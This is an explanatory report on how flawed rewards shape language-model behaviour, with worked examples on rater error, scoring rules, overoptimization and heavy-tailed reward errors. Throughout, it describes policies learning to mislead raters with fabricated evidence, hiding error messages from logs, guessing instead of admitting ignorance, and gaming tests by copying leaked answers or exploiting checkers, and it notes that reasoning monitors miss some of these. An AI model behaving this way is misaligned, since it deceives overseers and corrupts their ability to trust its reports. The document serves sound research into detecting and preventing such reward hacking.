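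Asking raters about facts separately does not fully solve the problem. As an attention check, the researchers included some texts that answered a different prompt. Crowdworkers marked these texts as less factual, although they had been told to judge facts regardless of the prompt. They seem to have let a low opinion of the whole text affect their judgment of its facts.

### Training against raters who miss errors

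*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens to such raters when a policy is being optimized. In one task, the policy read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, the policy wrote a program, and raters with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could write and run tests.

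For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena and one on people's judgements of arguments about similar questions. For programming they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest of its tests. The table compares the raters' verdicts before and after PPO training:

| Reward | Change in approval (points) | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
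|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. On the reading task, random guessing would be wrong half the time. Raters did only somewhat better than that at first, and they did worse after training with the task-specific reward.

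Raters tried at least as hard after the policy was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and on the programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after training. Between 71 and 90 percent of them got worse, depending on the reward, so the result was not due to a few gullible people. The most useful check was to train the policy with actual correctness as the reward. Correctness then rose, and the remaining wrong outputs misled raters far less often. This shows that the policy was able to improve but that the flawed rewards had not led it to do so.

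Before training, the policy's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, the arguments were consistent, and the invented evidence was more convincing. One argument about open-access journals cited fabricated economic statistics, and the rater gave them as a reason for agreeing.

On the reading task the rewards were both deficient and contaminated. They must have favoured something in the arguments that persuades people whether or not the answer is right, because approval rose, and a reward that responded to neither truth nor persuasion would have left it roughly unchanged. They also didn't penalize wrong answers strongly enough, since the check showed that a reward that did would have improved correctness as well. The size of the effect may be particular to small models and hurried raters. The raters had only three minutes for a passage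 of 5,000 tokens, and they were already approving over 40 percent of the wrong answers before training.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

More time helps raters only if they can see the relevant evidence. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) describes an assistant that installs software while the rater sees only a log. The assistant can add a short instruction that discards error messages. If the log then contains nothing about a package, the rater can't tell whether the assistant skipped the installation or hid a failure.

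They assume that the rater scores a log by its expected value, averaging over what might have happened. If $o(s)$ is what the rater sees when the true outcome is $s$, and $B$ is the probability the rater gives to each possible outcome, the learned reward is

$$R(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid o(s)\big)\, U(s').$$

Here is an example with invented values, in which the rater takes silence to mean a hidden failure 10 percent of the time and a skipped installation otherwise:

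| Outcome | Value to the designers | What the rater sees | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed | 6 | Success message | 6 |
| Not attempted | 0 | Nothing | −0.6 |
| Failed, error shown | −4 | Error message | −4 |
| Failed, error hidden | −6 | Nothing | −0.6 |

Suppose the installation works half the time. An assistant that shows its errors averages a value of 1 and a reward of 1. One that hides them averages a value of 0 but a reward of 2.7, so optimization favours hiding. The rater is already somewhat suspicious of silence, but hiding gets more reward until the rater thinks that silence means a hidden failure more than two thirds of the time.

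Lang and colleagues prove a general result for cases where the outcome fully determines what the rater sees. They compare a policy that is best by the learned reward $R$, but not by the designers' values $U$, with a policy that is best by $U$ but not by $R$. The first policy has a higher average $R$ and a lower average $U$, so its average $R - U$ is larger. That average equals the rater's average overestimation of outcomes minus their average underestimation. Compared with the second policy, the first must therefore increase overestimation, reduce underestimation, or both.

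They call the first effect "deceptive inflation", though their definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. Reducing underestimates can also do harm, in which case they call it "overjustification". For example, suppose a successful installation leaves no message. A rater who suspects that the assistant did nothing will score the silence low, so a policy scores higher by printing a long log that the rater would rather not read. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting describing last week's work, when fifteen minutes would do and the rest could go to planning.

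The theory assumes that the rater doesn't know how the policy behaves. A rater who knew exactly how it behaves and reasoned perfectly would judge correctly on average, even from an empty log. Real raters don't know exactly and don't reason perfectly, and as assistants do more of their work out of sight, raters will often have only the log to judge from. However, the paper's experiments are small simulations with an artificial rater.

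### When "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer

A scoring rule can also omit something that is easy to check, such as whether a response admits ignorance. Most tests of language models give an admission of ignorance the same score as a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is why models keep producing plausible falsehoods after training.

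The usual rule gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If the probability that an answer is correct is $p$, giving it has an expected score of

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p,$$

and "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero. A random guess at a stranger's birthday is right about once in 365 times, and under this rule it beats admitting ignorance.

Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for an error, where $t$ is a confidence threshold stated in the question. The expected score of an answer becomes

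$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. These are the expected scores at four penalties, compared with 0 for abstaining:

| Penalty for an error | Threshold | 30% sure | 60% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.80 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.00 | −3.00 | 0.50 |

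Penalizing wrong answers can make a large difference to scores over a whole test. Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly and would have a 20 percent chance of guessing each of the other 30. One model abstains on those 30 and scores 70. The other guesses, and its expected score is 76 if wrong answers aren't penalized, but only 4 if each wrong answer loses 3 points.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine use right-or-wrong grading. The same arithmetic applies to a reward when developers train on the same rule, as they do with many verifiable rewards. Suppose a model trained with GRPO, the algorithm discussed under length bias, but without its division by length, gives eight responses to a hard question. Four admit ignorance and four guess, and one guess is right. The right guess has an advantage of 2.65, and each of the other seven responses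 has −0.38, whether it is a wrong guess or an honest admission. The advantages total +1.51 for the guesses and −1.51 for the admissions, so training makes guessing more common even though three of the four guesses were wrong. A penalty of 3 for each error reverses this, changing the totals to −2.53 and +2.53.

Deficiency alone changes behaviour in the case of guessing, although it did not train a policy to agree more in the case of sycophancy. The reward has no term for guessing, so it rewards guesses that happen to be right without penalising the rest. Learned reward models may also be contaminated, because according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), they inherit annotators' frequent preference for confident answers over hedged ones. The InstructGPT raters, who were told to reward humility, show that instructions can push this preference the other way.

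There is some evidence that leaving out a reward for abstaining matters. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes training in which "I don't know" earned its own reward. Moderate rewards for abstaining significantly cut the number of wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

Kalai and colleagues show that false answers arise before the scoring rule is applied. A model that has only learned to imitate text will produce some, because many facts follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in its training data appear only once, they expect it to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The scoring rule helps explain why later training doesn't remove these errors. The rule is deficient only for designers who consider a wrong answer worse than an admission of ignorance. Someone who wants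 conjectures to test may be happy with no penalty for wrong answers.

### How often do leading models guess?

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from the independent evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, includes a measure of guessing. This is the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer rather than a partial one or none. In autumn 2026 the share was 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol, two newer models from OpenAI, both at maximum effort.

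The test also shows how much a ranking can depend on how errors are scored. Its accuracy score counts only correct answers, so errors carry no penalty. Its net score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, a penalty of 1 per error. Before the latest releases, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68 percent, but Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, with 54 to Fable's 46. These figures imply that Fable was wrong on about 22 percent of all questions, while Carbon was right on about 59 percent and wrong on about 5 percent. A penalty of 3 would widen Carbon's lead to roughly 45 against 2, though Fable might answer fewer questions if the instructions mentioned the penalty. These results don't show that different rewards caused the differences between the models.

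### Code that passes the tests

A program that passes its tests does what the tests check, which may be much less than the task requires. The programming part of Wen and colleagues' experiment is a clear example. The reward depended only on two tests per problem, out of an average of 34, so it left out the other tests and whether anyone could read the code.

After training, incorrect programs often passed all of the three to five tests a rater had written, whereas those from before training typically failed the first. The newer programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters had to rely on their tests instead of following the code. In one case, the rater accepted the new program but not the old one, even though the new one passed only 26.8 percent of the full set of tests and the old one passed 58.3 percent. The policy had learned to satisfy the simple tests that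 raters wrote, and no reward model had learned to favour persuasive code here.

Even a complete set of tests checks only the result. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained models on programming problems where the prompt included the solution and an instruction not to cheat. The reward was 1 if the program passed every test, so copying the solution was rewarded as much as working it out. A small model was already copying at the earliest stage they examined. In a version with mathematics problems, they disguised the answer as the problem's ID number.

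They then measured how well two methods could pick out the copied answers. One was a larger language model that read the reasoning and looked for signs of cheating. The other cut the reasoning short at various points, made the model answer at once, and recorded how soon it could earn the reward. A model that is copying needs very little of its reasoning. The scores combine the share of copied answers that a method found with the share of its accusations that were right, and 1 is perfect:

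| Task | Reading the reasoning | Cutting it short |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | about 0.7 | nearly 1.0 |
| Programming | below 0.1 | about 0.6 |

The researchers planted these gaps, so the figures show how hard it is to catch a policy that exploits one, not how often real rewards have them. Models also exploit gaps that nobody planted. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) cite a report by the evaluation group METR on leading models that exploited visible tests instead of completing the task. They caution that such examples don't show how common the behaviour is.

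Some evaluators now grade work on more than whether it passes tests or satisfies a rubric. Artificial Analysis runs a programming benchmark, FrontierCode, that measures whether a project's maintainer would accept a code change. In its version of a benchmark for legal work, a document that satisfies every rubric item gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. This rule is needed because a document can satisfy the whole rubric and still be untruthful.

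### Why omissions are hard to find

If adding a list or an emoji to a response changes its score, a tester can then ask whether that feature ought to matter. A quality missing from the reward doesn't change the score, but neither do countless other features, such as how many times a response uses the letter k, and nearly all of these should have no effect. Nothing about the reward shows which few should, so the tester has to think of a missing quality first and then find responses that differ in it.

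More comparisons from the same raters won't reveal it either. Lang and colleagues prove that different sets of values can produce exactly the same choices. In the software example, a successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the assistant discarded error messages. If the rater thinks it did so 10 percent of the time, the comparisons determine only the average value of success, which was 6. Success could be worth 6 in both cases, or it could be worth 5 with messages left on and 15 with messages discarded, since $0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 15 = 6$. No amount of data from this rater could rule out the second pair of values, which would give a policy trained on it a strong incentive to discard messages.

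Choosing the reward that agrees best with human raters can mean choosing the more deficient one. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, passing the two simplest tests correlated 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between raters. Passing all the tests, a less deficient measure, correlated only 0.49.

Reading the policy's output may not reveal much about what the reward leaves out. Padding is easy to spot after a few responses, but a well-argued wrong answer is hard to tell from a right one. Wen and colleagues point out that developers who spot-check their models are human too and can be misled by such answers.

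Automatic detectors show a similar but smaller difference. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) asked language models to identify responses that exploited a scoring method. Some responses were padded, which exploits contamination. Others passed a check without doing the task, for instance by writing the expected results into a program that was supposed to sort documents into groups. The four stronger detectors with complete results correctly classified 91 to 95 percent of the padding examples and 79 to 92 percent of the others. GPT-5 Nano, a weaker detector, did better on the second kind (86 percent, against 66 percent for padding). The two sets of examples came from different sources and tasks, so the kind of exploit may not fully explain the gap.

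Once someone has named the missing quality, testing for it is often no harder than testing for contamination. Chen and colleagues needed only small edits to show that judges ignored relevant changes, and the comparison with readers exposed the missing penalty for jargon. Contamination can also be hard to spot in a policy's output. In another of Wang, Joshi and colleagues' experiments, the checker accepted any negative number as correct. Models learned to put a minus sign in front of the final answer without changing the reasoning, and the language model that read the reasoning missed many of these cases. But a tester with access to the checker could find the fault by adding a minus sign to a correct answer and scoring it again. Edits of that kind would not expose the leaked answers, because a copied answer can be identical to one the model has worked out.

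## Which irrelevant influences does optimization amplify?

Brogden and Taylor, who set out the four faults in 1950, also worked out when a fault matters. As Gottfredson reports their rule, an employer who uses a biased criterion to choose between aptitude tests risks choosing the wrong ones, or giving them the wrong weights, only if the bias is correlated with the tests.

Suppose a test of mechanical skill correlates 0.40 with job performance and a reading test correlates 0.30. The employer can't observe performance and relies on a supervisor's rating, which is the sum of the worker's performance and the supervisor's liking for the worker. Performance and liking have equal variance and are uncorrelated. A test's covariance with the rating is then its covariance with performance plus its covariance with liking. If liking is unrelated to both tests, their correlations with the rating are 0.28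 and 0.21, so the mechanical test still looks better. If liking correlates 0.30 with the reading test, perhaps because the supervisor enjoys talking to well-read people, the reading test's correlation with the rating rises to 0.42, and the employer picks the wrong test. Similarly, the National Research Council says deficiency is most serious when the part of the job that the criterion leaves out is related to what the tests measure.

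Optimizing a policy against a reward model amplifies an irrelevant influence only if that influence affects responses to the same prompt differently. For example, a reward model might score every answer to a cooking question two points too high. This bias is large, but it has no effect on the policy, because optimization only compares answers to the same question. A bias towards length changes what the policy learns, because answers to the same question differ in length.

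### How far optimization moves a feature

Shapira and colleagues derived the exact size of the effect. The solution to the KL-penalized objective multiplies each response's probability under the base policy by $e^{r/\tau}$. Write $\beta$ for $1/\tau$, so that a larger $\beta$ means stronger pressure, and let $g$ be any feature of a response, such as its length in words. For a given prompt, the average of $g$ under the optimized policy is

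$$\mathbb{E}_\beta[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_0[g\,e^{\beta r}]}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_0[e^{\beta r}],$$

where the subscript 0 marks an average over the base policy's responses. Subtracting the base policy's own average leaves a covariance:

$$\mathbb{E}_\beta[g] - \mathbb{E}_0[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_0(g,\, e^{\beta r})}{Z}.$$

Optimization therefore increases a feature if the feature is positively correlated with $e^{\beta r}$ among the base policy's responses. If the pressure is weak, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$ and $Z$ is close to 1, so the feature's average changes by approximately $\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_0(g, r)$.

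For a feature that a response either has or lacks, this becomes simpler still. If a share $p$ of the base policy's responses have the feature and $\Delta$ is the reward gap, the change under weak pressure is about

$$\beta\,p(1-p)\,\Delta.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when half the responses have the feature, and it is close to zero when nearly all or nearly none do. For example, if a reward depends only on agreement with the user, with a gap of 0.2 and $\beta = 1$, optimization raises the rate of agreement from 50 percent to 55 percent. If the base policy agrees only 2 percent of the time, the rate rises to 2.4 percent. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a reward favouring agreement has little effect on a base policy that is confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes.

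Best-of-N has a similar formula. A response wins if the other $N-1$ draws all have lower rewards. If $q$ is the share of the base policy's responses with a reward no higher than this one's, that happens with probability $q^{N-1}$, and the change in the feature is

$$\mathbb{E}_N[g] - \mathbb{E}_0[g] = N\,\mathrm{Cov}_0(g,\, q^{N-1}).$$

With $N = 16$, a response at the 95th percentile of reward becomes 7.4 times as likely, and one at the median becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

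None of these formulas includes the target. A developer can predict which features will become more common from a sample of the base policy's responses and their rewards. The developer needs to know the designers' goals only to judge which increases are unwelcome. Employers usually have a harder time making this kind of prediction. Gottfredson points out that in practice it is difficult to know whether a criterion's biases are correlated with the tests, or whether it has any substantial biases.

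Predicting how a policy will drift requires a feature's covariance with the reward, which is distinct from its weight in the reward. The plain reward gap is the right quantity for this because it includes the effects of whatever accompanies the feature, though it is misleading about why a reward model prefers something. The double-rewrite method removes those effects. Skywork-Llama-8B, for example, penalized padding but still tended to give longer responses higher rewards on a general test set, so weak optimization against it should make answers longer, at least on prompts like those.

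### The three-feature example under pressure

If the features of a response have a joint normal distribution, these covariances are easy to work out. Let the features $x$ have mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and let the reward be the weighted sum $r^\top x$. Multiplying the normal density by $e^{\beta r^\top x}$ gives

$$\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2}x^\top \Sigma^{-1} x + \beta r^\top x\big) \;\propto\; \exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2}(x - \beta\Sigma r)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \beta\Sigma r)\big).$$

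This is another normal distribution with the same covariances, and its mean is $\beta\Sigma r$. So for normal features, the weak-pressure formula holds at any pressure.

In the earlier example, accuracy, candour and length are independent with standard deviation 1, the designers' weights are $(0.6, 0.4, 0)$ and the reward's weights are $(0.5, 0, 0.5)$. Optimization raises accuracy and length by $0.5\beta$ each and leaves candour unchanged. Length, the irrelevant feature, rises as fast as accuracy because the reward gives them equal weight and they vary equally under the base policy.

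Length doesn't make the result worse for the designers, since their weight on it is zero. The value of the average response rises by $0.6 \times 0.5\beta = 0.3\beta$, so it keeps growing with $\beta$. But the contamination wastes some of the optimization pressure. The KL divergence is $\tfrac{1}{2}\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(R)$, or $0.25\beta^2$, so a divergence of 1 corresponds to $\beta = 2$ and a gain of 0.60. At the same divergence, a reward for accuracy alone would have gained 0.85, and a reward identical to the target 1.02.

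These figures follow from a general formula for normal features. At a divergence of $K$, the gain in the target is

$$\mathrm{corr}(U, R)\;\mathrm{sd}(U)\;\sqrt{2K}.$$

Optimization achieves 59% of the possible gain, a share equal to the correlation of 0.59 between reward and target. That correlation gives little information about what is wrong with the reward.

Correlations between features change the picture. Suppose responses also vary in how many emojis they contain, the reward gives emojis no weight, and emojis correlate 0.4 with length. Emojis then rise by $0.4 \times 0.5\beta = 0.2\beta$, although nothing in the reward favours them. The reverse can also happen. If the reward gives length a weight of only 0.1, and length correlates $-0.3$ with accuracy because the base policy rambles when it is unsure, length changes by $(0.1 - 0.3 \times 0.5)\beta = -0.05\beta$. This reward is contaminated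 by length and yet makes responses shorter. So the label "contaminated" doesn't settle whether the contaminating feature will grow, and a feature can grow without being a contaminant. (A quality that the reward omits can also move in either direction, which the next section takes up.)

### Does the reward gap predict drift in practice?

Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on sycophancy. They divided the prompts whose reward gap they had already measured into a minority where the gap favoured agreement and a majority where it favoured correction. They then applied best-of-N to a different language model, using the same reward model to select answers, and recorded how often the selected answer agreed with the user.

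As $N$ grew, agreement became more common on the prompts with a positive gap and less common on those with a negative one, as predicted. A rough measurement, made in advance on other models' responses, was therefore good enough to predict the direction of the change. The test could hardly have refuted the formula for best-of-N, which is a mathematical identity, but the formula applies only to the responses of the policy being optimized. The gap was measured on responses from other models that were instructed to agree or correct, and it compared average rewards, whereas best-of-N depends on the highest rewards.

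It is less clear that agreement itself caused the drift, because best-of-N would also amplify any difference in style between the two kinds of answer. The covariance rule applies either way, since it predicts that agreement will increase along with anything that accompanies it, but the cause matters a good deal to a developer deciding what to fix.

They also found that a model was more sycophantic after PPO training than before it. This result is harder to interpret because most prompts had a gap in favour of correction, so one might have expected training to reduce sycophancy overall. The total change depends on how many prompts had a gap in each direction, how large the gaps were, and how undecided the base policy was on each prompt. The PPO training may also have used a different reward from those in the test.

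The formula describes an exact optimum, which training only approximates. For example, the formula would not have predicted the long wrong answers that GRPO caused by dividing by response length.

### When the pressure is strong

Features of real responses are not normally distributed, and under strong optimization the shape of their distributions matters more than the weights the reward model gives them. Once an answer is completely correct, optimization can't make it more correct but can nearly always make it longer.

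Suppose half of a base policy's answers are correct, whatever their length. Every answer has at least 200 words, and the number of words beyond that follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 100. A correct answer earns 1 more than a wrong one, and each additional 100 words earns 0.5. Correctness and length then contribute equally to the variation in reward. Optimization has these effects:

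| Pressure ($\beta$) | Correct answers | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 300 words |
| 0.2 | 55% | 311 words |
| 1 | 73% | 400 words |
| 1.8 | 86% | 1,200 words |

At $\beta = 0.2$, both features have risen by about a tenth of a standard deviation, as the covariances predict. Between $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = 1.8$, the share of correct answers rises by 13 points while the average length triples. As $\beta$ approaches 2, the average length grows without limit. The reward is the same throughout, but length outpaces correctness because the share of correct answers is nearing its maximum of 100%, while answers can always get longer.

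As $\beta$ increases, $e^{\beta r}$ gives more weight to the highest rewards, so eventually the upper tail of the rewards determines the result and the average hardly matters. This can even reverse the direction in which the policy drifts. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which all the agreeing answers have a reward of 1, while a correction usually has a reward of 0 and occasionally a much higher one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the base policy's answers agree with the user, and that one correction in a hundred has a reward of 3 and the rest have 0. The average reward is then 0.97 higher for agreement than for correction. At $\beta = 1$ the optimized policy agrees 70 percent of the time, but this falls to 60 percent at $\beta = 2$ and 20 percent at $\beta = 3$.

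Best-of-N behaves the same way. With 4 draws, the selected answer agrees with the user 92 percent of the time, because a set of 4 answers seldom includes one of the rare corrections. The share falls to 61 percent with 100 draws and 8 percent with 500. If a few of the agreeing answers had very high rewards instead, strong optimization would increase sycophancy even on a prompt where the average gap favoured correction. A developer who measured only the average gap, or tested only small values of $N$, would have no warning of either reversal.

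### Gao and colleagues' curves

Researchers already knew that too much optimization against a reward model could make responses worse, but no one had measured the effect carefully, mainly because doing so takes a great many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on pairs of responses that the gold model had labelled. They then optimized a policy against each smaller model and checked the results with the gold model.

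At first the gold reward rose along with the smaller model's reward, and later it fell while the smaller model's reward continued to rise. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \gamma d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha' - \gamma' \ln d).$$

The constants depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data. For best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\gamma$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, the peak is at a divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 draws. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks at $\ln d = \alpha'/\gamma' - 1$.

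Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had smaller values of $\gamma$ and $\gamma'$, so the gold reward declined more slowly. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size. A larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

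Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach a given gold reward, so the same divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimization for both methods. Adding a KL penalty to the reinforcement learning had much the same effect as stopping earlier, and didn't improve the gold reward at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues suspect that this result depends on the training settings.

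The term $\alpha d$ agrees with the three-feature example, where the gain in the target is also proportional to the square root of the divergence. Gao and colleagues make a similar calculation for a reward equal to the gold reward plus independent noise. Optimization then divides the increase in reward between the two in proportion to their variances, so if the variances are equal, half of the increase is in the gold reward. Length plays the role of the noise in the three-feature example, where it accounts for half of the increase in reward.

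They point out that noise of that sort can only slow the growth of the gold reward, never reverse it. Contamination that stays unrelated to the target can therefore explain a disappointing gain but not a loss, so the decline must have another cause. They think the main cause is that the policy begins to produce responses unlike any the reward model was trained on. Their example is the one already discussed under length bias, in which the reward model continues to reward length after length has stopped helping.

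The gold reward in these experiments came from another reward model. If that model gives lists higher scores, a policy that writes more lists counts as improved. The curves therefore measure how the smaller models differed from the gold model, but not any contamination they share with it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, noting that labels can also differ from what people intend.

### How much optimization the data can support

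Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If the values of possible responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, no policy trained on $M$ comparisons and limited to a divergence of $K$ can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

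$p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With plenty of data, the limit is $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, which is what a reward identical to the target achieved in the three-feature example. When $K$ is larger than the logarithm, further optimization can't increase the gain, because the comparisons don't contain the information to guide it.

The logarithm grows slowly, so increasing $2pM$ from 1,000 to 10,000 raises the limit by only 15 percent. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the permitted divergence in line with $\ln(pM)$, since a smaller divergence gives up possible improvement and a larger one risks overoptimization.

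They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. It accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the gains, and it fit both best-of-N and a method that reweights responses by their reward. This gives a firmer basis for deciding how far to optimize than Gao and colleagues had. But the formula does not help to identify which features will grow, because the model behind it gives each response a value and no features, and the only obstacle is not knowing that value. If the raters favour length, more comparisons will measure that preference more accurately.

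### Errors with heavy tails

In the example with exponential lengths, optimization went smoothly until $\beta$ reached 2. For some distributions there is no safe range at all.

Suppose the reward $r$ is the target $U$ plus an error $\varepsilon$ that is independent of everything else about the response. Then $e^{\beta r}$ is the product of $e^{\beta U}$ and $e^{\beta \varepsilon}$. The average of $e^{\beta\varepsilon}$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the formula for the optimized policy, so it cancels. At a given $\beta$, the policy's average $U$ is the same as it would be without the error, although the policy moves further from the base policy. This is the closest counterpart to Brogden and Taylor's harmless bias. But the cancellation works only if the average of $e^{\beta\varepsilon}$ is finite. An error is heavy-tailed if very large errors are likely enough to make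 that average infinite for every positive $\beta$.

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if a reward model's error is light-tailed, relaxing the KL penalty lets the optimal policy reach any level of utility. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies reach an arbitrarily high reward with no more utility than the base policy, even with the KL penalty.

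Suppose, for example, that the chance of an error greater than $t$ is $1/t^2$, so that one response in a trillion has an error above a million. A policy gives such a response once in every thousand answers and otherwise behaves like the base policy. Its average reward is higher by about 1,000 or more, but its KL divergence is only 0.02 because the change affects so few answers. Users notice no improvement. If the error were instead normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the one-in-a-trillion response would have an error of about 7, and the same change in policy would raise the average reward by 0.007.

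Kwa and colleagues searched for very high rewards in existing reward models and found results consistent with light-tailed errors, so the models they tested were not at immediate risk of this disaster. They warn, however, that heavy tails are common in real-world quantities and that future rewards may come from other sources.

Best-of-N is safer in this respect. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards, the reward that best-of-N can reach grows only as a power of $\ln N$. The covariance formula suggests that this is because best-of-N can make a response at most $N$ times as likely as it was, whereas the policy in the example made some responses a billion times as likely.

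Later work has examined which tail is heavier. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes results for several kinds of distribution. Optimization remains useful when the true goal has a heavier tail than the error, but it becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail gets relatively heavier. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) applies a similar idea to problems with right and wrong answers, comparing the rewards of correct and incorrect responses. Even if rewards in general are heavy-tailed, accuracy can keep improving with $N$, provided the highest rewards mostly belong to correct responses.

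In the three-feature example, the target rises with every increase in $N$, even though half of the reward's variance comes from length. Wang and colleagues report in their survey of reward hacking that the target inevitably improves at first and then declines under a broad class of methods like best-of-$N$, but the example shows that this can't be true for every reward.

### Features that the base policy hardly ever shows

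All these predictions depend on the base policy's responses, and a feature that never occurs in those responses has zero covariance with the reward. In the formula for a yes/no feature, $p = 0$ makes the predicted change zero whatever the reward gap. This is correct for the exact optimum, because multiplying a probability of zero by $e^{\beta r}$ still gives zero.

A language model, however, gives nearly every string of text some small probability. Suppose one response in a billion contains a phrase that raises the reward by 5. A developer who samples 10,000 responses will almost certainly not see the phrase and will estimate its covariance with the reward as zero. That estimate is close enough at $\beta = 1$, where the phrase appears about once in seven million responses. At $\beta = 5$, the phrase's original odds are multiplied by $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion, and it appears in nearly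 99 percent of responses.

Best-of-N would need hundreds of millions of draws to find such a phrase regularly. Reinforcement learning can find it sooner if intermediate steps also raise the reward. Gao and colleagues describe best-of-N as searching close to the initial policy, whereas each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy that the previous step produced. A response that was too rare to sample at the beginning may be fairly common after a thousand updates have favoured milder versions of it. But if no intermediate step raises the reward, training may never find the phrase, even though the exactly optimal policy would use it often.

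Shapira and colleagues' proofs include a result that suits this situation better than the prediction from the base policy. The rate at which a feature changes as $\beta$ increases is its covariance with the reward under the current policy:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \beta}\,\mathbb{E}_\beta[g] = \mathrm{Cov}_\beta(g, r).$$

In the example, the phrase has almost no covariance with the reward at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 4$ it appears in about a third of responses, and the covariance is close to its maximum. A developer who resampled the policy at intervals during training could see the phrase spreading between these two values of $\beta$, but only by looking for it or happening to notice it in the responses.

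## When does optimization harm what the reward leaves out?

The covariance formula applies to every feature of a response, including qualities that the designers want but the reward leaves out. Optimization can lower, preserve or improve such a quality, depending on whether it is correlated with something the reward measures, whether it competes with rewarded qualities for limited effort, and whether habits learned in training carry over to unscored behaviour.

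### Correlation with a rewarded feature

In the three-feature example, optimization left candour unchanged because candour was unrelated to accuracy and length. Suppose instead that candour and length have a correlation of −0.5, perhaps because the base policy's longest answers are the ones in which it bluffs. The reward's weights on accuracy, candour and length are still $(0.5, 0, 0.5)$. The average change in candour is $\beta$ times its covariance with the reward:

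$$\beta \times 0.5 \times (-0.5) = -0.25\beta.$$

Candour now falls by $0.25\beta$, although the reward omits it. Accuracy and length still rise by $0.5\beta$ each, so the value of the average response rises by $0.6 \times 0.5\beta - 0.4 \times 0.25\beta = 0.2\beta$. At a KL divergence of 1, the gain is 0.40 instead of 0.60. If the correlation were +0.5, candour would rise by $0.25\beta$ and the gain would be 0.80. The reward is the same in all three cases, so a developer who knows only that it omits candour can't predict which way candour will move.

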